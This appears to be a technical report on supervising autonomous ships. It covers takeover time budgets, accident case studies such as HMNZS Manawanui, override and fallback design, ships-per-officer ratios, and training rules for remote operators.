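time available > recognising + alerting + noticing + building the picture + deciding + acting + the ship's response

A company can give the officer more time to take over, usually by having the system alert the officer earlier, or it can shorten the steps involved. The easiest step to overlook is understanding the situation, because an officer can have both hands on the controls within seconds and still not know which ship the alert is about.

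### Response time and response deadline

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) uses two times to determine when an operator may leave the controls. The maximum response time is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe in the same circumstances. The operator may leave the controls only while the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time.

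Both numbers are worst cases. If a company instead set its alerts to give officers exactly the average response time, roughly half of the takeovers would come too late.

Some systems can calculate how long they can keep control and alert the operator before that time runs out. Others can keep control for a while but can't calculate how long, so the operator has to judge how long it is safe to be away. An officer who is out of the loop is less able to judge that, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer which kind the system is.

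Each function has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If the system can hold its course for an hour and run the engine for ten minutes, but can avoid traffic for only three, the officer has three minutes to take over.

Rødseth and colleagues sketch a design in which the system alerts the operator to intervene and keeps steering until the operator takes control, so that the operator has time to respond. If the operator has not taken control by a deadline, the ship goes into a "minimum risk condition", such as stopping and holding its position.

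### What researchers have timed

Few people have timed takeovers on ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. In a first experiment on highly automated inland vessels, Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found that even simplified takeovers were likely to last more than 20 seconds. Wróbel and colleagues (2025) surveyed the response times to expect on conventional merchant ships. The answers varied widely and ran to minutes, including the walk to the controls. In an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, the outcome depended on whether shore operators had 20 or 60 seconds.

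The 20-second figure is best treated as a minimum. The estimates in minutes are more realistic for an officer who has to cross the bridge, but they come from a survey and were not timed.

The system does its part of the handover faster, at least for faults its designers expected. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) tested a navigation system over five days and 40 runs, from a restricted channel to the final mooring. The system estimated how wrong its position might be and compared that with the largest error it could tolerate, two metres in the channel. As its sensing got worse, it passed more authority to the operator.

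The researchers disturbed one or more sensors in 16 controlled events. The system detected a fault after 3.17 seconds on average and completed a controlled recovery after 6.34 seconds. It identified every fault, and the researchers recorded no case in which it kept control unsafely. In one docking run with several faults at once, it aborted at five successive decision points.

These figures cover faults that the researchers introduced, so they don't measure how long the system would take to detect a fault nobody had anticipated. On the *Royal Majesty*, the autopilot never detected that its positions were wrong, so no alert came and the officers' response time made no difference.

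Researchers have studied takeovers in cars far more than on ships, and the methods used for cars also suit ships well. They fix the time between the alert and the danger, then record when the driver first brakes or steers and how well the car avoids the danger. Both measurements are necessary because a driver can react quickly but wrongly.

Drivers' takeover times don't apply directly to ships' officers. A driver sits at the controls facing the road, while an officer usually has more time but may be at the chart table or in a cabin. Rødseth and colleagues also think ships have a greater need than cars for a person who can step in, because software generally can't predict what someone at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation.

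### Two ships meeting head-on

Two ships approach each other head-on, each at 15 knots. They close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. Suppose the officer must start turning by the time the ships are two miles apart, allowing for the time the ship takes to respond. An alert at six miles leaves the officer eight minutes, and an alert at three miles leaves two minutes.

The next table adds up the time each step takes an officer who is awake on the bridge but doing paperwork. All the times are assumptions, because no experiment described here has timed the steps separately.

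| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 5 seconds |
| Reaching the controls and the display | 15 seconds |
| Building a picture of the traffic | 90 seconds |
| Deciding what to do | 30 seconds |
| Giving the order | 10 seconds |
| Total | 2 minutes 30 seconds |

This officer would have five and a half minutes to spare after an alert at six miles, but would be 30 seconds late after an alert at three. The distance at which the alert has to come is

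last safe distance + closing speed × response time.

With the assumed total, that is 2 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 3.25 miles. The result depends heavily on where the officer is and what they are doing. Rødseth and colleagues give the one-minute and 20-minute figures below only as rough indications.

| Officer | Response time | Alert at 6 miles | Alert at 3 miles | Alert needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified scenario, inland vessel | At least 20 seconds | Up to 7 min 40 s to spare | Up to 1 min 40 s to spare | 2.2 miles |
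| Awake, busy with another task | 1 minute | 7 minutes to spare | 1 minute to spare | 2.5 miles |
| Awake, doing paperwork (sum of assumptions) | 2.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes to spare | 30 seconds late | 3.25 miles |
| Asleep in a cabin | 20 minutes | 12 minutes late | 18 minutes late | 12 miles |

An alert at 12 miles is possible but not very practical. Many ships that look threatening at that distance will alter course or pass clear by themselves, so the alerts would repeatedly wake the officer for nothing.

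The calculation also shows why a company should set alerts by time rather than distance. If both ships were doing 20 knots, the alert at six miles would leave six minutes instead of eight. If the container ship were overtaking another vessel with a speed difference of three knots, the same alert would leave 80 minutes.

Limits that the system can predict are much easier to handle. A ship at 15 knots covers five miles in 20 minutes, so a system that may not navigate inside a port approach can wake the officer five miles, plus a margin, before the boundary. The IMO Code's examples of alerts include one for a critical system that "is about to exceed" the conditions it was designed for. Sudden cases, such as an unlit boat two miles ahead or a radar that fails in traffic, should determine how far the officer may go from the controls.

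### The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*

An officer can notice a problem in time, act at once and still fail to take over. This happened on the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui*, which was surveying uncharted water near a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024. The ship had no autonomous navigation system, only an autopilot that held a heading. Two swivelling propellers, called azimuth thrusters, drove and steered it.

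NZDF's *Court of Inquiry*, the New Zealand Defence Force's report on the loss, reconstructs the evening from the ship's voyage data recorder.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340 degrees, towards land |
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot takes over the steering |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch orders a turn to starboard; the thrusters don't follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm sounds on the electronic chart; nobody comments on it |
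| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern; the ship keeps going ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge and hears that full astern isn't stopping the ship |
| 18:17:59 | The ship strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain full control of the thrusters |

The officer had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the first order that had no effect and the grounding. Switching off the autopilot would have taken a few seconds. But the people on the bridge believed the steering had failed, so they tried more power, the bow thruster, full astern and the anchors.

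More power made things worse because the thrusters evidently responded to the orders for power but not to the orders for direction, so the ship sped up towards the reef. At 18:15 it was about half a mile away, doing 6 knots. At that speed it would have reached the reef in five minutes, but it got there in three.

After the autopilot was off, someone on the bridge said, "It was in auto and I didn't realise". Once the crew had control again, they tried to drive the ship off but failed. They abandoned her that evening, and she later caught fire and sank. The court found no evidence of a steering or control failure.

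Human factors researchers call this a mode error, in which an action that would be right in one mode has a different effect, or none, because the system is in another. Palbar Misas and colleagues describe a related case aboard the destroyer USS *John S McCain*, whose crew thought they had lost steering while control was passing from one station to another. The crew mishandled the controls, and the ship veered off course and collided with a tanker.

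The *Manawanui*'s crew wrongly diagnosed a thruster failure, but the procedure for that failure would still have worked, because its first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. Nobody did this until after the grounding, although the officer and his supervisor had been talking about machinery breakdown drills less than half a minute after the autopilot took over.

The navy's first public account, NZDF's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), attributes the grounding to human error, which is accurate but too general to help a designer much. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) adds twelve contributing factors, including haste, distraction, poor supervision and gaps in training. The supervisor had not completed all the thruster courses, and neither he nor the captain held the required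 endorsement for that ship.

The recording also points to a weakness that better training would only partly fix. The port thruster stayed fixed fore and aft while the starboard one steered, and from this the court inferred that the autopilot was on. An officer three minutes from a reef can't be expected to work that out and needs to see the mode in plain words beside the control that isn't responding.

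### An aircraft that had already saved itself

On the *Manawanui*, the crew did not know that the automation was still in charge. In 2018, the crew of a Watchkeeper, a British military drone, intervened without knowing that the automation had already acted, and destroyed the aircraft. Lynch, Banks and colleagues analyse the drone accident in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* for lessons about controlling ships from shore.

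Two pilots in a ground control station were landing an unmanned aircraft in a crosswind at West Wales Airport, with three other people in the room. The automatic landing system didn't detect that the aircraft had touched down, so it abandoned the landing, as designed, and the aircraft began to climb for another attempt. An alert appeared on a display, but it was not prominent and nobody saw it.

The pilots saw grass on the video, and the aircraft appeared to be standing still on it, so they concluded that it had landed and run off the runway. The camera was facing backwards, in the position that protected its lens during landing. Air traffic control had also just told them that the aircraft was down.

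One pilot ordered the landing aborted two to four seconds after the system had already aborted it (the paper gives both figures). Two seconds later, when nothing seemed to have happened, he cut the engine. The aircraft was about 40 feet up, and it glided across a road and into a tree.

Lynch and colleagues worked from the official accident report with the help of four specialists, so their account of what the pilots were thinking is an interpretation. They recommend a more conspicuous alert, perhaps with a sound, and training in when to rely on the video. They also suggest that it might be better to switch the video off during landing. A ship's officer would rarely have to decide in six seconds, and they acknowledge that decisions at sea are usually less urgent.

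The same mistake could still happen at sea. In the earlier crossing example, an officer called in the middle of an avoiding turn would be tempted to steer back towards the other ship. A takeover display should therefore begin by showing what the ship is doing, why, and what will happen if the officer does nothing, which is sometimes the safest choice.

### An override that doesn't depend on the diagnosis

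The IMO Code requires that people can override an autonomous navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it overrides. But an officer who doesn't know that the automation is on has no reason to press a button that disengages it, even if the button meets all these requirements.

A control that takes priority as soon as someone moves it avoids the problem. Christensen and colleagues gave their shore operator a joystick that works this way. With a similar control on the *Manawanui*, the first order to starboard would have disengaged the autopilot. However, someone could knock the lever by accident and leave the ship with nobody steering, so the override should require a firm movement and trigger a distinctive sound.

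The ship can also compare what the officer orders with what the thrusters or rudder do. If the two differ for more than a few seconds, the display could show "Your order is not being followed: autopilot on". Every drill for a loss of steering should start with switching to manual, whatever the officer thinks the cause is.

An override can easily lose its independence from the navigation system. If the button sends its signal through the same computer, one frozen computer disables both. Every override from shore also depends on the data link. If that fails, the remote operator cannot override the system until the link is restored, and nobody can know in advance how long that will take.

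### Can an out-of-the-loop officer always be prepared?

If the constant readiness that the Code requires means being ready to act immediately, an officer who is out of the loop cannot comply, and neither could a conventional watchkeeper who has spent the last two minutes studying a chart.

The Code's provision for ample time would then make little sense. A more workable reading is that the officer must always be able to become ready before the response deadline. An assessor can test this for each part of the voyage by comparing the time the officer needs to become ready with the time available before the deadline.

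The officer doing paperwork can take over in time in the open ocean if the system reliably gives eight minutes' warning. In a strait, where alerts may leave only two minutes, that officer would be too late, and so has to stay at the controls and follow the traffic as if steering the ship. The officer asleep in a cabin would be too late almost everywhere, unless the system can detect every limit 20 minutes ahead or the ship can keep itself safe in the meantime.

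So the rule for where the officer may be has to change along the route, and the crew need to know in advance where it changes. A company might require the officer to be at the controls in a strait and on the bridge along the coast, but allow work in a nearby office in mid-ocean. It should base these limits on the slowest responses it has recorded from its own officers, including those at four in the morning.

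### What a fallback state buys

If the officer can't be ready in time, the ship has to keep itself safe for longer. The Code provides for this with a predefined fallback state for a ship that leaves its operational envelope. The designers must be able to test this state, and the ship must notify the crew and remote operators when it enters that state. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If it leaves the envelope and no fallback state covers the situation, the company's contingency plans apply.

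In terms of the time budget, a fallback state adds time to the deadline:

response deadline + time the fallback state stays safe > maximum response time

If the officer is asleep and the alert comes at three miles, the fallback would have to keep the ship safe for at least 18 minutes. The difficulty depends on where the ship is. A stopped ship drifting at 1.5 knots moves nearly half a mile in that time, which hardly matters in mid-ocean but could put it aground near a reef.

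Stopping does little to give the officer more time when another ship is coming the other way. Even if the container ship could slow from 15 knots to 5 at once, the ships would take three minutes instead of two to close the mile between the alert and the last safe manoeuvre. A loaded ship loses speed slowly, so the real gain would be smaller. Turning 40 degrees to starboard at three miles would help much more. The ships would pass about a mile apart about six minutes later (ignoring the time taken to turn), and the officer could use those minutes to catch up.

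| Fallback | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | An obstacle or a closed area ahead | The ship is in a storm near a shore, or another vessel is close behind |
| Hold position with thrusters | Small vessels in sheltered water | Wind or current is too strong, or the fault is in the thrusters |
| Turn towards water already checked | A single approaching ship | The system can no longer detect what is in that water |
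| Stay on the approved track | A short loss of the data link | Traffic crosses the track and the system can't avoid it |

No single option in the table is safe everywhere. Rødseth and colleagues prefer the term "minimum risk condition" because a fully safe condition may not exist, for example when a ship's engine has stopped at sea, as happened when the *Viking Sky* drifted towards the Norwegian coast. The choice also has to match the fault, since a system that has lost its radar is poorly equipped to choose a clear direction to turn.

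Christensen and colleagues built a system that uses camera images to choose a fallback manoeuvre. They wanted it to handle situations where the danger depends on what an object means, such as a boat flying a flag to warn of a diver in the water. A conventional collision avoidance system treats that boat as an object to steer round and doesn't allow for people underwater.

A fast monitor checks for scenes unlike those the vessel has encountered before. When it finds one, the system draws several short, numbered paths over open water on the camera image. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, picks the most cautious path or has the vessel hold its position. The operator can take over with the joystick at any moment, and the model can't change the voyage plan.

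The researchers compared the model's choices in 40 harbour scenes with people's judgements of which paths were acceptable and which was best. The model's choices matched these judgements more often than simple rules such as keeping course or keeping to starboard did, and they stayed further from fires. Models that answered within ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. In a trial on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert through the fallback manoeuvre to the operator taking control.

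Ten seconds is short compared with the time a person needs to take over, though a ship at 15 knots travels 77 metres in those ten seconds. Newer models are probably faster and better at interpreting such scenes. But the result applies to a harbour vessel that can stop and hold its position, and a large ship in a busy strait has fewer harmless options. Forty scenes are also too few to show how often the model would choose badly.

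Every fallback state also needs a trigger. The *Manawanui*'s autopilot was holding the heading it had been given and had no fault to detect, so a fallback triggered only by a detected system fault would never have started. Catching that kind of error takes a separate monitor that compares the ship's track with the nearest danger, regardless of what the navigation system has been set to do. When working close to reefs, the monitor would sometimes stop the ship unnecessarily, and the crew would have to resist the temptation to switch it off.

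## Deciding how many ships one officer can supervise

The time budget for a takeover assumes that the officer is free when the alert comes. An officer ashore who supervises several ships may be busy helping one of them when another sends an alert. Giving each officer fewer ships would make this rarer, but it would also remove much of the reason for moving officers ashore.

### What the savings depend on

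Suppose a company moves the watchkeeping post from each of six ships to a control room. If each officer ashore supervises one ship, the company still needs six officers on duty and has saved no posts. With two ships each it needs three officers, with three ships each it needs two, and with all six on one desk it needs one. The share of posts saved is

1 − 1 / ships per officer

The saving is 50% at two ships, 67% at three and 83% at six, so most of it comes from the second and third ships.

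Håvard Nordahl, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, argues in its article *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* that ships must become more independent so that one crew can oversee several. The article cites a 2021 industry forecast that shipping would lack about 89,000 officers by 2026.

Cost matters too. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, interviewed and observed 44 maritime professionals, mainly in Nordic ferry services. One control centre told them that its business depended largely on cutting onboard crews, which it said accounted for 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes. Where rules require those crews to stay on board, the company pays for both them and the control room. A company in that position has a strong motive to propose a high ratio of ships to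 officers, so an assessor should ask what evidence supports it.

### Ratios on paper and ratios in use

Projects have assumed quite high numbers. The MUNIN prototype gave each operator six simulated ships. Drawing on MUNIN, Ottesen's *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships* describes an aim of up to ten ships at once but warns that this strains human limits. One company told Man and Persson that it envisaged two navigators and one engineer for four to six ships, or two to three ships per navigator. These figures are design assumptions and don't show that an officer can supervise that many ships.

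The clearest ratio in use in 2026 is for engineers. Massterly, a Norwegian company owned by Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen, has been moving the chief engineer's job ashore. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the company received approval to do this for one ship in July 2025, expanded to two ships per operator that October, and began a trial with three (*Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*) in February 2026. SINTEF reports that all three now operate without a chief engineer on board, and that one chief engineer in the control centre oversees them.

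The person ashore looks after the kinds of systems listed in Kongsberg Maritime's original plan: power management, ballast water and deck machinery. Navigators and captains are still on board. Kenneth Vestly, who worked the first three-ship shift, told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". A navigator supervising three ships with no crew would have nobody on board to talk to, and would usually have less time to respond to a crossing vessel than to a problem with a ballast pump.

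The published evidence on navigation is vaguer. Haagensen gives no number of vessels per operator for Ocean Infinity. Kia (2026), in *Beyond Technology Scaling remote operations*, reports that the Belgian company Seafar has equipped more than 55 inland vessels and logged over 25,000 hours. Kia lists the move from one vessel to several among the changes Seafar's operators face, but gives no ratio. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, says the survey trade is only beginning to move away from one operator per vessel. Massterly's figure of three ships is not a precedent for navigators, because it is for a different job.

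### Estimating the number with fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can supervise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it for robots in 2003. The formula is

ships = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a ship can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the officer needs to deal with it. If each ship can safely go 50 minutes alone and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the officer can use those 50 minutes to help five other ships, and so can supervise six in total (50/10 + 1).

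This schedule works only if the officer switches between ships instantly and no ship has to wait. If waiting and reorientation add 5 minutes to each interaction, the result is 50/15 + 1, or 4.3, so the officer can supervise four ships.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) made this kind of correction for unmanned aircraft in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) summarises the three sources of waiting in their model. An aircraft waits while the operator works out and carries out a solution, is busy with other aircraft, or is still responding to a new situation.

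In a simulation of identical, independent aircraft, including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell also modelled a highly automated system in which the operator dealt only with exceptions, much as an officer would with an autonomous navigation system. Predicted capacity still fell by 36%. A 67% cut would reduce an estimate of six ships to about two, and a 36% cut would reduce it to just under four.

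The correction is harder to apply than it appears in the worked example, because the time a ship spends waiting depends on how many other ships the officer is supervising. A company can't measure the wait with two ships and then use that figure to calculate whether six would be safe.

Numbers from other vehicles don't help much either. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which the benefit of adding simulated robots leveled off at about eight per person. That study's researchers thought the number depended heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026), which uses fan-out to choose the size of drone fleets, allows 33 seconds for manual control and 5 seconds to regain awareness. In the head-on encounter described earlier, the officer was assumed to need 90 seconds just to build a picture of the traffic.

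The result also changes during a single voyage. If a ship in a strait can go only 2 minutes without attention, the formula gives 1.2, so the officer can supervise only that ship. In mid-ocean, where the same ship might need 10 minutes of help every four hours, neglect time is 230 minutes and the formula gives 24.

Interaction time has to include routine checks as well as responses to alerts, so a calculation that counts only the responses doesn't justify giving one officer 24 ships. An officer who supervises six ships and spends two minutes on each every 20 minutes, looking at the cameras and checking the position, uses 36 minutes of every hour before responding to any alerts.

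### When two ships need help at once

Take three ships that each need 10 minutes of help every four hours, at random times. The officer is busy helping them about 12% of the time, which looks comfortable. But when one ship calls, each of the others has a 10 in 240 chance of already needing help. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 10/240)² ≈ 8%

The three ships make 18 calls a day between them, so on average one or two calls a day arrive while another ship needs help. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of ships, along with the share of posts saved.

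| Ships per officer | Posts saved | Calls a day | Share that overlap with another ship's | Overlapping calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 12 | 4% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 67% | 18 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 83% | 36 | 19% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 90% | 60 | 32% | 19 |

Going from three ships to six cuts posts by another 17 percentage points but produces nearly five times as many overlaps. The true overlap figures would be somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes that every ship gets help immediately, and a ship left waiting can also overlap with the next call.

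An overlap is dangerous only if the second ship needs help before the officer is free. In the earlier head-on encounter, an alert at six miles left the officer five and a half minutes to spare. An officer partway through a 10-minute job on another ship will need longer than that to finish in 45% of overlaps. If every call were that urgent, three ships would produce about two late responses every three days. If each ship could keep itself safe for 20 minutes, almost no responses would be late. The time a ship can wait therefore matters as much as the number of ships, and a reliable fallback state may let one officer supervise more ships than working faster would.

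Average workload can be falsely reassuring. The robotics paper *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would keep a shared operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Real calls don't come at random either. If fog settles over all three ships and each needs help every hour instead of every four, the share of calls that overlap rises from 8% to 31%. A shared software fault is worse. If a faulty update makes all three systems hand over control at the same moment once a month, it adds only 3 calls to the month's usual 540, but the officer has to steer three ships at once. A lost connection at the centre could have the same effect, and Man and Persson saw a connection fail during one of their visits.

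A company can make it less likely that several ships will need help at once by updating one ship at a time and by not giving one officer three ships that will reach port together. It can also reduce the number of calls for help. Halving them cuts overlaps to about a quarter, because there are half as many calls and each is half as likely to come while another ship needs help. On one hybrid ferry that Man and Persson visited, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false. Fixing those would be a good start before giving an officer another ship.

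The usual answer when several ships have trouble at once is a second crew. In the design SINTEF describes, another remote crew takes responsibility. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet while a colleague deals with a critical event. Participants thought this could be fragile with more ships. One reason is that fog can overload every desk at once, so the backup may not be free to help.

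Backups also reduce the saving. At three ships per officer, twelve ships need four officers. Adding one backup makes five, so the company saves 58% of the posts instead of 67%.

### One vessel or three

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of the number of vessels supervised. Its 32 participants supervised simulated vessels from shore, and each made two interventions. In the first, a handover, the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the participant. In the second, a takeover, the participant had to detect the event and take control.

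| Factor | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
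| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

The drop in performance with three vessels is the most important result here, but it doesn't prove that three is unsafe. It also doesn't show where the limit lies, because nobody supervised two vessels or six. The five factors had two conditions each, which makes 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. That is enough participants to compare one vessel with three across the whole group, but too few to show whether decision support makes up for the extra vessels, which a buyer would want to know. Everyone did the handover first, so practice may have helped with the takeover.

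The 20- and 60-second windows are also much shorter than an officer usually has in open water. They suit a harbour, a narrow channel, or a failure that comes late.

An officer supervising several ships can easily miss a brief chance to take over, because they have to be looking at the right ship at the time. Suppose an officer looks at three ships in turn for a minute each, leaving each unwatched for two minutes. A problem visible for 60 seconds would go unseen a third of the time, and one visible for 20 seconds would go unseen 56% of the time. An officer watching only one ship has a chance of seeing every such problem on it. The overlap calculation leaves out this risk because it counts only ships that call for help.

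A laboratory study gives some idea of why a second vehicle makes the work harder. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had 12 students monitor automatic systems, either one at a time or two together. One system assigned unmanned vehicles to tasks, and the other kept a vessel on a set path. The total number of tasks was the same either way.

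| Measure | One at a time | Two together | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 39.8 | 48.3 | 0.82 |
| Situation awareness | 25.0 | 16.6 | 0.63 |
| Being out of the loop | 12.7 | 15.9 | 0.76 |

Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation explained by the other factors, and these values are very large. But the students rated their own awareness, and people may feel less aware without missing more. The result is still useful because the total work stayed the same, so the strain came from dividing attention.

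The students' awareness was lower when they monitored two systems of different kinds than two of the same kind. This suggests giving an officer similar ships, but Ottesen warns that similar ships in similar situations are easy to mix up. In this carry-over effect, the officer wrongly applies what is true of one ship to another. For example, an officer who has just turned one ship to starboard in deep water might order the same turn for its sister ship, which has a shoal on that side. Experienced mariners described the same risk to Man and Persson.

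Identical controls save the officer from relearning each ship, and a different colour, a large name and a small chart of the nearest danger on each screen make the ships harder to confuse. In a second experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 22 students, showing the systems' reasoning raised the share of correct answers from about 75% to 82%.

### What the MASS Code requires

The IMO Code sets no fixed ratio of ships to officers. It relies on minimum safe manning documents, which state the people a ship needs and whether each works on board or ashore. A centre that operates several ships should have one document for each ship, together with a master plan covering watchkeeping and other tasks. Every government that issued one of the documents must approve the plan, so if the ships fly three flags, the strictest government may in effect set the ratio for all of them.

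The master plan matters because separate documents may not show that ships share an officer. Three documents may each require a navigator on watch, and the centre may fill all three posts with the same person. The manning provisions don't specify how to count that person. An assessor should ask for a plan that lists every ship each person is responsible for in each hour.

Manning has to cover fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. During an emergency alarm, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. If one of them had been supervising three ships, someone else has to be available to take the other two. A backup who has been following the ships can do this far sooner than one called in from another room.

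Under the Code, "it may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind a centre's approval after a change, such as adding a second ship to a centre approved for one. The government can decide how much of the work to repeat. A cautious company would repeat the review for the third and fourth ships, since the number of overlaps grows faster than the number of ships.

### Should the rules fix a number?

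A fixed maximum is easy to inspect. It would also protect careful companies that assign three ships to each officer from competitors that cut costs by assigning six. If the limit were three, an officer asked to take a fourth ship could refuse by citing the rule.

A single limit is hard to choose because the same officer might manage one ship in a strait and several in mid-ocean. A limit strict enough for the strait would rule out most of the savings elsewhere. A more generous limit would soon become the normal staffing level, including in the strait. The experiments described here compared one vessel with three, or one system with two, which is too little evidence to justify a worldwide figure.

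For now, the case against a single number for the whole industry is stronger, but each centre should have a written limit that changes with the conditions. It could count a ship in a strait or in fog as a full load, one on an open coast as half and one in mid-ocean as a quarter, and allow each officer one full load. When fog is forecast, the centre's supervisor can then bring in another officer before the ships start sending alerts. These weights are invented, and a real centre would have to derive them from its own records.

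A company can estimate whether one officer could supervise three ships without putting anyone at risk. It first gives every ship its own officer for a few months and logs when each call begins and ends, and how long the ship could safely have waited. It then combines the logs of three ships and counts the calls that a single officer would have answered too late. The logs must cover the same dates so that the count includes times when fog or a shared fault led to calls from several ships at once. The result is a best case, because the logs don't show the time lost in switching between ships or the problems an officer would have missed while attending to another ship.

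Massterly's steps from one ship to two and then three, three or four months apart, are a sensible model for further increases. A company should be just as ready to return to the previous number.

### Signs that the ratio is wrong

The centre's records will show some of the strain, though each sign has other possible causes.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ships enter a fallback state before anyone answers | Too many ships | A slow data link, or a deadline set too short |
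| Officers send an order to the wrong ship, or use the wrong name on the radio | Too many ships | Similar names or identical screens |
| The backup takes over ships several times a week | Too many ships | One faulty ship makes most of the calls |
| One ship goes unwatched for long periods | Too many ships | Its pictures are poor, so officers avoid them |
| Officers regularly take on unrelated work during the watch | Too few ships | The system rarely asks for help, but still needs checking |
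| Officers often step in where the system was coping well | Too few ships | They know of a weakness that the designers don't |

Assigning an officer too few ships wastes money and may cause boredom, but a log with few events is a weak reason to add a ship. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, boredom had little effect on performance, but supervising more vessels lowered it. Giving the officer real navigational work on the existing ships reduces boredom without creating more overlapping demands. If the company still wants to add a ship, it should first check whether the officer on duty during the worst day in its records could have handled one more.

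## Training and certifying supervisors, and keeping their skills

One officer's ability to handle a day like the worst in a centre's records depends partly on what that officer has learned and how recently they practised it. Officers trained on conventional ships already know most of what a supervisor needs, but they have fewer chances to use it when overseeing an autonomous system. Their training has to teach them the rest and keep their existing skills usable.

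### What the international convention covers

The 1978 International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) sets the minimum that ships' officers everywhere must know. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* describes two large revisions since then. The 1995 revision added a detailed code of competences, and the 2010 revision changed the rules on rest and expanded training for new technologies, among other things.

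STCW separates the operational level, for officers in charge of a watch, from the management level, for masters and chief mates. A candidate for a first deck officer's certificate normally needs 12 months of sea service within an approved training programme. Officers must renew the certificate every five years, usually by showing that they spent at least 12 months of that time at sea.

The convention applies to people serving on board ships, so by itself it doesn't cover an officer who supervises from an office. IMO began another review of the convention in 2024 and had found more than 400 gaps by February 2025. In early 2026, governments were working on the chapters for deck and engine officers. IMO's list of topics for those chapters includes cybersecurity but not remote operation. IMO's safety committee expects to consider the revised text for approval in 2029 or 2030, so a company setting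 up a remote watch now has to rely on interim schemes.

### What a supervisor still has to know, and what is new

The European Maritime Safety Agency funded CMOROC, a study of what remote operators need to know. In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) compared the STCW tables with the work of a future centre for a short-sea feeder ship, a ferry and a bulk carrier. They concluded that a remote navigator needs nearly all the competences of an ordinary watchkeeper. The one clear exception in navigation was finding the ship's position from the sun and stars. Medical care and personal safety are unnecessary only when nobody is on board.

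This was expert judgement, not a test of performance, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the STCW tables leave room for interpretation. But it is easy to believe, because an officer who checks the system's 40-degree turn in the earlier crossing example needs the same knowledge of the rules and grasp of passing distance as one who orders it. Even the exception may not hold for a supervisor on board, since a sextant is accurate enough in mid-ocean to check the satellite position independently.

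The fullest published syllabus on the new subjects for everyday use is in *MGN 703* (2024), a guidance note from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) for companies that operate uncrewed workboats. Much of the syllabus deals with connectivity. Operators learn how weather affects the data link, how to switch networks, and which functions to keep when the link weakens. For example, if the link can carry only two of a ship's twelve camera feeds, an officer who keeps the two nearest the bow may lose sight of a crossing ship 45 degrees to starboard and of the water the system is about to turn into.

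Operators must also be able to explain the limits of the automatic systems, switch between steering modes, and check that the steering and propulsion respond to their orders. Practising the last two skills might have helped the crew of the *Manawanui*, who did not realise the autopilot was on.

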